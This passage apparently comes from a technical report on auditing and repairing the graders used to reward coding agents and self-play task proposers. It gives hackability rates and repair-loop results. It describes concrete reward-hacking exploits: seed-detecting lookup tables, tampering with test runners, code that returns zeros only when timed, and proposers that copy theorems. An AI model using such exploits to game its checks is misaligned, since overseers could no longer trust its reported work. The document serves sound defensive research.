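The rate is uncertain because it comes from only 49 tasks. These were the first 50 in the dataset, minus one whose reference fix failed in Rajan's setup, and they come from only 2 of its 12 projects. If Rajan had drawn them at random, the 95% interval around 11 of 49 would run from about 13% to 36% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). That interval doesn't cover any error from the way the tasks were chosen. An audit of 200 randomly chosen tasks that found the same share would have an interval of roughly 17% to 29%, and its result would apply to the whole dataset.

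The rate also depends on which differences count. Some of the exploits were blatant, such as a patch that behaved differently only when particular tests were running. Others were borderline, such as a patch that handled an empty list, which the issue mentioned, but not the other kinds of empty collection that the reference fix covers. A person read all the passing patches in this part of the audit. Counting only those the reader labelled clear hacks gives 8 of 49 tasks, or 16.3%. Counting only differences on an input that the issue describes gives 4 tasks, or 8.2%. The agreed scope should settle which rule applies, but the stricter counts are worth reporting beside the main one.

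### Why a stronger attacker raises the rate

Rajan then repeated the attack with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three independent runs. Three more runs withheld the reference fix.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (average 57.8%) | 9 to 12 (average 21.8%) |
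| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (average 32.0%) | 3 to 7 (average 10.2%) |

The tests were the same in every row, so SWE-bench Verified has no single hackability rate; each rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Individual runs also missed exploits. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run with the fix, but 35 different ones across all three. A report should therefore state which model attacked the tests, what it could see and how many times it ran.

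A policy in training normally has access to neither the hidden tests nor the reference fix. The 32.0% rate reflects those conditions better than the 57.8% rate, although the attacker in that case could still see the tests. The higher rate is still useful for deciding which graders need repair, because it includes exploits that exist even if a policy doesn't find them soon.

Withholding the reference fix also made false alarms much more common. Of the 91 passing patches from these runs, 28 (31%) were the reference fix. When the attacker could see the fix it had to avoid, only 6 of 141 (4%) were. Rajan suggests that when a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The attacker described one of its "exploits" as the minimal true fix.

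It may also have remembered some fixes from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 using a short hint to reproduce the fix for one of Rajan's three discarded tasks. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who counted every passing patch from such an attacker as a hack would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

Public benchmark results can't replace the comparison with a reference. Rajan looked at results from 134 models and found that their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to reflect how easy the tasks are to pass rather than models exploiting weak tests, because the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for tasks where Sonnet 5.5 could get any patch to pass, honest or not. Combining three attack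 runs left some evidence of an additional effect from weak tests, but Rajan calls it modest.

An audit that runs code can also be wrong. When a patch didn't fit completely, one of Rajan's scripts applied the parts that did and ran the tests without reporting a problem, so the result was for a different patch from the one submitted. In another part of the audit, on R2E-Gym's training environments, Rajan had saved only excerpts of the attacker's files, so we know only that between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks were hackable. Auditors should keep every attack in full and make the check stop if a patch doesn't apply completely.

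### Newer benchmarks and deliberate damage

The November revision also covers benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task once seeing what a normal agent sees and once with the tests (up to twice on one benchmark). An attack counted as a hack only if it also failed a new test, or a corrected grader, that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed hack |
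|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The rate for SWE-bench Pro V2 is striking because its maintainers had already repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks. One of the hacks was a table of the queries in the tests. For another 35 of the 100 tasks, the probes were inconclusive about a passing patch, and Rajan didn't count these tasks. On the two Terminal-Bench releases, only an attacker that had read the grading code succeeded. All four rates are probably too low because there were so few attempts per task.

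Attacks by a model also miss some grader flaws, which Rajan found by damaging correct results. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and maps. Rajan corrupted the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks in known ways, for example by scaling the values, adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for 5 of these tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. One grader checked only the number of rows in each table and its lowest value, so it accepted a table with its most important entries missing.

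None of the one-shot attacks had found these five faults. A more persistent attacker, given an hour per task, finished its attempts on four of the five tasks, and all four failed. Attackers look for shortcuts, whereas deliberately damaging a correct output reveals tolerances that are too wide and fields that the grader never reads. This method needs no language model, so it makes sense to use it before paying for attacks, but it does require a reference output and an idea of what would make that output wrong.

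### Wrong fixes that training has already rewarded

An attack shows only what a grader would accept, so Rajan applied the same comparison to public training data to see what one had actually accepted. The developers of SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with artificially inserted bugs, had released 5,016 trajectories that they used to train a coding model. They had kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward.

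Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 of the collection's 123 projects, excluding patches identical to the reference fix, and got a usable result for 873. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input. Most of the differences involved behaviour that the issue didn't mention, but 169 patches (19.4% of the 873) differed on a case that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 under fixed criteria and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless variations such as a different order or format, and 18 as unclear.

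Rewarding some of these patches would teach a model bad behaviour. One patch detected the random-number seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login service. In other cases, the grader wrongly accepted work that was simply incomplete, such as a program that loaded only 400 of its 589 components.

In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. If the audit had treated every difference from the reference as an error, it would have reported 19.4% or even 60.7% instead of 6.9%. The audit had to judge which differences matter, and that judgement is the weakest part of the basis for the 6.9% figure.

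All the reviewers were language models from one family, and no person labelled any of the 169 cases. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes already judged wrong and judged 32 more to be wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must call a fix wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. Their agreement is only modest support, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes. A single author also carried out the whole audit. An easy improvement would be to have two engineers label a random sample of the 169 cases.

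The same procedure classified 5.4% of 485 trajectories from R2E-Gym as wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's newer Open-SWE-Traces collection, a stricter review classified 2.3% of 384 trajectories as wrong fixes. The choice of projects and the review rules varied, so these rates don't show that one dataset is cleaner than another.

Checking the grader before training costs little. Rajan's probes of the SWE-smith data cost about $46 in model fees, and the original attack on SWE-bench Verified cost $1.43. Developers can also use each confirmed exploit as a test case when they repair the grader.

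### Correct work that the grader refuses

Attacks on the grader find false accepts, but an auditor also needs to look for false rejects, which are correct solutions that get no reward. A good place to start is the tasks that strong models keep failing. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these tasks.

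In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One task called for a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the maintainers' patch fixed three, and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

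Later papers disagree about what this audit found. The BenchJack paper describes flawed tests that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI's own page instead reports tests that reject correct solutions, and Rajan cites it that way. OpenAI's version is also more plausible because the audit covered tasks that o3 kept failing. Tasks with overly lenient tests are easy to pass, so they would rarely be in that group. Because of this selection, 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of all 500, and OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 in this audit.

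OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

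This audit found both kinds of error. Tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements led to false rejects, while tests that covered too little of the requested feature led to false accepts. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. Rajan's attacks found exploits in 23% of the sampled tasks in the repaired version. The two audits used different tasks and methods, but the comparison suggests that reading tests misses many exploits that attacking them would find.

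An auditor can also check for false rejects before training. The reference solution should earn the reward, and so should several correct solutions that people or models wrote independently of it. If only the reference passes, the tests probably depend on its details. Engineers should also review any task that no model solves, to decide whether it is hard or impossible.

An impossible task does more harm in training than an occasional false reject, because if its grader has an exploit, that exploit is the only way for the model to earn reward.

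## Repairing a grader and checking the repair

A careless repair can create an impossible task of this kind if the test that blocks an exploit also rejects honest solutions. A repaired grader must stop rewarding cheating and still reward correct work, and an auditor can check both by running code.

### Why one patch is seldom enough

Blocking one exploit often leads models to cheat in another way. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe this happening as they repaired SWE-bench Pro. A frontier model had copied the published fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it passed only 237 of those once they blocked GitHub. With the network closed, some agents instead tampered with stored copies of the software libraries that the code depended on. The original grader ran in the agent's own container, so this tampering could affect the result even though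 it didn't appear in the submitted patch.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates the route an exploit takes from the information it reaches. Replaying a recorded exploit tests only whether the patch closed that route. In the paper's case studies, a patch could pass the replay while the model could still reach the same protected information another way. The researchers therefore let fresh agents attempt the patched task and reviewed every new pass by the standard that had exposed the original exploit. No attempt got through the final patches, but they tested only three repairs this way.

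### Attack, patch, solve, repeat

Zhong and colleagues automate this cycle in what they call the hacker-fixer loop, which gives three roles to language models.

1. The hacker tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and each new one starts with a summary of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and records the task as robust.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the tests or the environment to block it. It can't change the task description. If it decides that the "attack" was an honest solution, it leaves the grader alone.
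3. The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the failure to the fixer.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. Many tasks have several independent exploits, so the hacker often finds another after the fixer blocks the first.

Letting a weak hacker read the grading code helps it find more exploits, and so does having the fixers share a pool of repairs to code that many tasks have in common. The stronger models that later test the repairs can't read the grading code. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same grading code, so a repair made for one works for the rest. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

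Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, served as both the hacker and the fixer. After the repairs, the success rate of attacks on KernelBench fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with publicly documented exploits also fell, from 62% to 0%. These figures come from a single task, with 49 unaided attacks per model. Zero successes in 49 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

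The 0% also depends on a correction the team made after the loop had finished. To save money on KernelBench, they had replaced the solver with the fixed reference solution. The reference never used PyTorch's standard function for adding custom GPU code, but most honest solutions did. The fixers broke this function while blocking exploits. The reference still passed, but the final grader rejected every honest solution from both test models. One fixer had corrected the problem in round 11, but later rounds re-imported the faulty version from the shared pool.

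The team then showed a fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. Gemini's honest attempts now passed 98% of the time and Opus's 92%, and attacks still failed. But when the team made the same change to the grader from round 5, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks rose from 0% to 61%. The excessive restrictions had been hiding exploits that the loop hadn't yet repaired, so an auditor who loosens a repair has to attack the grader again.

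On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model did play the solver, the gains were smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with documented exploits. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For example, in a task about debugging logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test caught faked results but also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common way to keep a model's weights small. The solver had passed once, which showed only that some honest solution still worked.

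The documented exploits survived so often because they tamper with the programs that run the tests, and those programs shared a container with the model's work. Adding tests doesn't help much if the model controls the program that runs them. In a variant where the hacker couldn't read the grading code, the repairs raised these exploits' success rate from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues think the repairs added scripts that the exploits could use.

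### Grading in a separate sandbox

The October version of the loop, by Zeng and colleagues, starts by moving the grader out of the model's reach. The software runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files it creates or changes. It uses this record to derive a list of files, called an output specification. Only the files on this list may be copied from the model's container into a clean one that holds the tests.

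Dan and colleagues use a simpler form of separation. They save the model's changes as a patch and apply it to a fresh copy of the task. Under the old arrangement, a script got full marks by replacing the program that ran the tests, without editing any source code.

After the separation, Zeng and colleagues run up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker relative of the GPT-5.6 Sol model that they use for testing. The fixer can change the output specification as well as the tests. A repair takes effect only if it passes three checks:

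- **Patch review.** A model rejects repairs that weaken the tests, hide them or change what the task requires.
- **Replay.** Every honest solution collected so far must still earn the reward.
- **Fresh solve.** A model that has seen neither the grading code nor the reference must solve the original task.

The last check can catch errors that replay misses. In one image-classifier task, a repair passed all 11 replays, but a new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the tightened output specification left out. The fixer put the file back in the specification and kept the new defence.

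The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded per attempt on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the documented exploits but barely affected an attacker that could read the grading code. The repairs then reduced that attacker's success rate by a further 33 points. The three checks kept honest solutions working. Without them, the same attacker's success rate was slightly lower, at 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. An attack success rate therefore means little without the honest pass rate, because a grader that rejected everything would also stop every attack.

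The 102 tasks aren't a typical sample, because Luna could both solve and hack all of them. The results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. There, Opus 5's success without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its honest pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. The recorded model fees, which exclude some review calls, averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $1.65 on SETA.

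Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then making one repair, with the same three checks. Opus 5 still beat the repaired grader in 83.3% of attempts with the grading code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The loop cost about six times as much, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but one task shows how repetition can help. In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the one-off repair relied on a comparison function that the submitted code could disable. The loop's hacker attacked this function, so the fixer removed the grader's dependence on it. Opus 5 later beat the one-off version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

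A task that the loop records as robust can still have exploits. One KernelBench task asks for a faster program to average numbers on a GPU. The hacker submitted a program that gave correct answers when checked but skipped the work and returned zeros when timed, so the fixer made the grader check every timed run. The hacker then submitted a program that computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer changed the input for each run. After that, the hacker failed three times and the loop stopped. Opus 5 still found an exploit by doing the work on the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

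### What the remaining gap means for training

The 12.1% figure for Opus 5 after the repairs is probably too optimistic, even though it looks like the relevant one because a policy in training normally can't read the grading code. Neither team trained a policy on its repaired graders, so this is an inference.

The attackers behind the 12.1% figure made three attempts per task and were not trained on the results. A policy in training gets a reward after each attempt, so over many updates it can learn what the grader accepts without seeing the grader's code. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 306 attempts, three for each of the 102 tasks, has about a 3% chance of exposing it. A training run with 100,000 attempts would produce it about ten times, and each success would make it more common.

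The 63.1% isn't a forecast either, because some exploits depend on details that an attacker can easily find in the code but would hardly ever hit on by chance, and because the attackers were told to cheat, which a policy usually isn't. The rate with the code is better read as a sign of how much is left to discover, which can be a lot even after repairs. On 53 KernelBench tasks that Zeng and colleagues had repaired, Opus 5 never succeeded without the code but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it.

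A developer should therefore keep attacking the grader during training, preferably with recent checkpoints of the policy. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacking model from the same generation as the policy will tend to find the same exploits.

### The acceptance rule

Both loops rely on models to write repairs, and Rajan measured how often such repairs are wrong. For 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests meant to fail on a known exploit. A filter ran each test on the reference solution, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on it. In a separate run without the filter, one faulty test required a function to decode HTML characters, though the function is meant to encode them. A grader that included such a test would give the correct fix no reward.

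A model judge read each test that got through the filter and decided whether the test would block its exploit. Rajan then ran the tests to check. In the three runs that used the filter, 42 of the judge's claims that a test blocked its exploit could be checked this way, and 16 were wrong because the exploit passed the new test too.

These errors add up when a developer counts repaired tasks. In the run without the filter, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of the 8 tasks with real exploits were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The sample is small and Sonnet 4 is an older model, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Whatever the rates, there is reason to run the tests, because they determine whether a task was repaired, while the judge's verdict is only a guess.

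Once a developer adds a new test, a submission must pass it as well as the old tests, so the new test can remove a reward but never grant one. The new test is therefore acceptable only if the exploit fails it and the reference solution passes it, which is one of the four possible results.

| Reference solution | Exploit | Effect of adding the test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit and keeps the correct solution |
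| Passes | Passes | Doesn't block the exploit |
| Fails | Fails | Blocks the exploit but also refuses correct work |
| Fails | Passes | Refuses correct work and still rewards the exploit |

**A repair test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit.** A test that crashes or doesn't run on the reference solution counts as failing on it. Rajan's filter let such tests through to the judge, and they account for 18 of the 26 uncheckable verdicts in the filtered runs.

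The rule is a minimum, since it covers only one correct solution and one exploit. The KernelBench graders that rejected all honest work would have satisfied it. An auditor should therefore also replay other honest solutions, run a fresh solve and try a new attack.

Later results suggest that models can meet the rule if someone enforces it. Rajan's audit of the SWE-smith training data eventually found 324 wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. For 290 of them, models wrote a test that satisfied the rule. None of the tests they wrote for the other 34 satisfied it.

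### Repairing, dropping or keeping a task

Not every flagged task needs a repair, and some aren't worth one. For example, in the last round of the SWE-bench Pro repair, automated audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. 23 engineers then spent 404 hours, or about two per flagged task, checking whether each flag was correct and, if so, where the fault lay.

If the flag was wrong, the engineers left the task alone. If the task description was at fault, they corrected it, but kept the correction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, could work from the new text and pass the hidden tests. If the fault lay in the tests or the environment, they usually dropped the task. In the end, 68 of the flagged tasks had been repaired, 43 were unchanged and 89 had been removed. A final review changed another 340 tasks, mostly in their grading files, and all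 the remaining tasks got a more secure shared grader. Dan and colleagues then confirmed that the reference solution passed every task and an empty submission passed none.

Their engineers didn't write new tests, so they dropped 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests. Dropping them was safe but may have been wasteful. When Rajan later found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark, models wrote a test for each of the 23 that satisfied the acceptance rule. Dropping a task makes more sense when a developer has thousands of similar ones, but a rare task that teaches something the others don't may be worth repairing.

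A numerical score can help decide which tasks to look at first, but it can't show that a repair worked. Rajan rated 50 tasks on a weighted score that included how often exploits passed and how well the tests separated good patches from bad ones. The score put 38 tasks in "keep", 11 in "fix" and 1 in "drop". Three of the 11 had no real exploit, only copies of the reference fix. After the unfiltered repairs, 10 of the 11 scored high enough to keep, although only one had a repair that worked.

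For some tasks, no test can satisfy the rule. In one Terminal-Bench task, the model must overwrite a file several times before deleting it so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The developer should either run such a task on different infrastructure or drop it.

A repair can also block the exploit but leave a task that no model solves honestly. Luo and colleagues call such a task "structurally sealed" and don't count it as ready for reuse. The task may be hard or broken, so it should stay out of training until an honest solution passes.

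## Checking tasks that the training system writes for itself

Engineers can test a fixed collection of tasks for exploits, and repair or drop the faulty ones, before training starts. In self-play, a proposer writes new tasks at every update, too many for people to review, so a software filter called the admission gate decides which ones the solver trains on. An audit has to examine both the gate and the proposer's reward, because the reward determines what kind of task the proposer keeps submitting.

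### How the proposer earns its reward

Proposer rewards are usually based on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts at a new task that pass. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest reward, 1 − s, which is highest when the solver always fails. *Absolute Zero* uses the same rule, but gives no reward when the solver always fails or always passes.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a medium-difficulty reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the solver's pass rate, so the reward peaks when the solver passes half the time. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools and gives the full difficulty reward for any solve rate from 0.25 to 0.75. Outside that range the reward falls off along a bell curve, and it is zero if no attempt matches the proposer's own answer.

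The table works out all four rules for a solver that makes eight attempts.

| Passes out of 8 | 1 − s | 1 − s, but 0 at both ends | Medium difficulty | Band from 0.25 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

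Under the plain 1 − s rule, an impossible task gives the proposer the highest reward. The other rules remove that incentive. But all four depend only on how often the solver passed, so a task that the solver fails because it is badly written can get as much reward as a difficult one.

### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

One task type in *Absolute Zero* shows how this can happen. The proposer receives an existing program and writes several inputs for it and a short message describing what it does. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message.

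Suppose the solver sees that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4, and learns from the message only that the program transforms a number. Doubling and squaring both fit. If the hidden pairs come from squaring and the solver picks each half the time, the solve rate is 0.5. The task would receive a reward of 0.5 under the rule in *Absolute Zero* and the maximum of 1 under the medium-difficulty and band rules. The solver can't learn anything useful from it, because nothing in the task favours squaring over doubling.

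Similar problems can arise in tool calling. In Tool-R0, a task consists of a user's request, a list of available tools and a reference call that counts as the right answer. If the request asks for a flight without giving a date and the reference call contains one, the solver can pass only by guessing the date. Tool-R0 therefore checks that the reference tool is on the list, that the call has all its required arguments, and that each argument's value appears in the request.

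While the proposer trains, however, these checks only contribute to its reward. In Acikgoz and colleagues' formulas, an argument value missing from the request lowers that reward by 0.2, while the right solve rate adds up to 1. A later filter selects the tasks that the solver trains on. The check on values also passes a reference call that uses the wrong date, if the request mentions both a departure date and a return date.

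It is less clear how often proposers exploit such gaps. Huang and colleagues say that training for medium difficulty alone frequently leads a proposer to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, but they don't report a rate. Their formula gives no reward for a task the solver never passes, so a proposer would be rewarded for such a task only if the solver sometimes passed it by luck. They did measure the solve rate on accepted tasks, which drifted up to about 0.70 in ordinary self-play. This shows that accepted tasks were becoming easier, but it doesn't show what kinds of tasks the filter rejected.

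Acikgoz and colleagues report rare cases of hacking that passed their checks and gave the solver poor training data, mostly with smaller models. They don't count these cases either. Removing the difficulty reward isn't an attractive solution, because it lowered their solver's average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

### Copies that pass every check

*CompassPlay* (2026) measures a proposer hack that a validity check would miss. Its proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that would move the solver's parameters in the same direction as a reference task would. This is meant to reward tasks for what they teach, since two tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in value.

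In the theorem-proving experiment, the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The proof of the original theorem also supplied the reference direction, so the proposer could easily score well by repeating the theorem. At iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies, with an overlap with the original above 0.8. Overlap is the number of distinct words and symbols that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. With a plain difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

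A separate audit put all names into a standard form before comparing the statements, and found that 77.5% of the eligible theorems at the checkpoint examined were exact copies apart from their names. After the researchers multiplied the reward by one minus the overlap, the share of renamed copies at the audited checkpoint was 1.0%.

The proof checker had worked correctly. The copies were valid theorems with valid proofs, and the solver still failed some attempts at them, so they looked like tasks of suitable difficulty. The main result didn't reveal the problem either. The run full of copies solved an average of 3.1 more target theorems than the run with the difficulty reward over the checkpoints compared. With the overlap penalty, the advantage grew to 13.6. Chance could explain these small differences, since each method had only one run, but it can't explain a copy rate of 96%.

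Rewarding novelty alone also eliminated copying, but that run solved 7.9 fewer theorems than the run with the difficulty reward. A check for copies is therefore useful for correcting a reward but is a poor replacement for one. An auditor should also check whether the proposer can see the material that its reward compares tasks with. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, the proposer couldn't see it, and the reward had no overlap penalty.

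### Regret as a proposer reward

PAIRED, an older method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with impossible tasks by using two solvers. A proposer builds environments, such as mazes, for a protagonist, which the developers want to train, and an antagonist, which is on the proposer's side. The proposer's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Both solvers score 0 on an impossible maze, so the proposer's reward is 0. If the antagonist succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the protagonist in 30%, the reward is 0.6, and the antagonist's successes show that the maze can be solved.

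Regret also deals with the ambiguous number task above, because average regret is zero when two agents guess equally well. But this depends on how the system estimates regret. If it compared the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, a coin-flip task would have a regret of about 0.5.

Exploits are a bigger problem for an auditor. If the antagonist has learned to cheat the grader on 95% of its attempts while the protagonist solves 30% honestly, the regret is 0.65. The proposer would then learn to write tasks that allow that exploit. This follows from the formula and isn't a reported result. An auditor of a regret-based curriculum therefore has to read the antagonist's attempts as well as the protagonist's.

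Parker-Holder and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 by making small edits to environments with high regret. Some recent methods drop the second agent and directly estimate how much the solver would learn. SOAR, from 2026, trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks and rewards the group based on how much the copy improves on reference problems. *CompassPlay* approximates this improvement without the extra training. In its comparison, 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours, while 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR took 109. As the copied theorems show, the tasks still need checking even when the reward is for learning.

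### What an admission gate can check

*Absolute Zero* accepts a program only if it runs without an error and returns something, avoids a list of packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output when run twice. Any task that meets these conditions enters the pool, even if it earned the proposer no reward, so changing the proposer's reward doesn't keep an unsolvable task out of training.

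Zhao and colleagues run each program twice to save computation, but two runs are a weak test of whether a program always gives the same answer. If a program gives one answer in 95% of runs and another in 5%, two runs will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the program passes the check about nine times in ten. It would still pass a ten-run check about 60% of the time. A program with two equally likely outputs passes a two-run check half the time, but a ten-run check only 0.2% of the time.

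The runs should also differ in conditions that can change a program's output. Python can print the elements of a set in a different order each time it starts, so a program may give the same output twice in one process and a different output in a later one. An auditor can rerun a sample of admitted programs in fresh processes, on another day and on another machine.

Tasks without a program to run need other checks. For tool calls, Huang and colleagues check the format, apply rules specific to the type of task, and ask the current solver for ten answers. The majority answer must match the proposer's reference answer. This removes many ambiguous tasks, but the proposer and the solver start as the same model, so they may share a misunderstanding that lets a wrong reference answer pass. For logic puzzles, a program confirms that each puzzle has exactly one solution, which is much stronger evidence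 than agreement between the two models. Their comparison doesn't measure how much the filter contributes, because the ordinary self-play baseline also filters its tasks.

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train a small model to improve web pages. Many of the tasks come from generators, programs that damage finished pages. Before a generator is used in training, its hidden grader must fail the damaged page but pass the original and two independent correct repairs. The task must not reveal the answer, and more severe damage must make it harder. These tests exclude generators whose graders accept damaged pages, as well as those whose graders accept only one particular repair.

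Another rule in the same system limits the reward for doing nothing by capping the score of the unmodified starting page at 0.4. Choubey and colleagues measured the reward that a policy could get without solving the task, and three of the seven task families exceeded the cap, at 0.41, 0.46 and 0.48. In the worst family, the task was to make a desktop page work on small screens, and an untouched page kept the credit for functions unrelated to screen size. Choubey and colleagues also describe scoring changes that remove the excess. An auditor should measure the reward available without solving the task even when the design includes a rule to limit it.

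AutoEnv, a 2025 system that generates environments automatically, adds a check with two models of known strength. The stronger model should outscore the weaker one. If it doesn't, the score probably reflects chance or a broken grader more than skill. The check needs enough attempts to be reliable. If the true success rates are 60% and 40% and each model makes 20 attempts, the weaker one will tie or beat the stronger one about one time in eight. With 100 attempts each, this happens about once in 400.

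A task can pass this check and still be exploitable, because strong models are often better at cheating too, as they were in the attacks by Zeng and colleagues. A generated grader should still be tested with the same kind of attack as a human-written one.

### Training with and without the gate

*Survive or Collapse* tests how much the gate matters. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, to play both proposer and solver. In the coding version, the solver predicts the output of a Python program that the proposer wrote, as in *Absolute Zero*. A second version replaces Python with a small language of 15 operators and two integer variables. Each expression in this language has only one possible result, and the model had not seen the syntax before.

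The experiment varies three parts of the system:

- The solver earns its reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same task.
- The proposer's reward is always 1 − s, but the solve rate counts matches either with the real output or with the output that the proposer claimed.
- In the coding version, the gate either admits only programs that run and give the same output twice, or it is off and admits anything in a readable format.

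There are eight combinations, and the researchers ran seven of them on both versions.

| Gate | Proposer's solve rate uses | Solver earns reward for | Accuracy, coding | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
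| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the gate on, coding accuracy rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71, even when the solver never learned which answers were right. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward. The ungated models also got worse at the related skills of writing code and finding an input that produces a given output.

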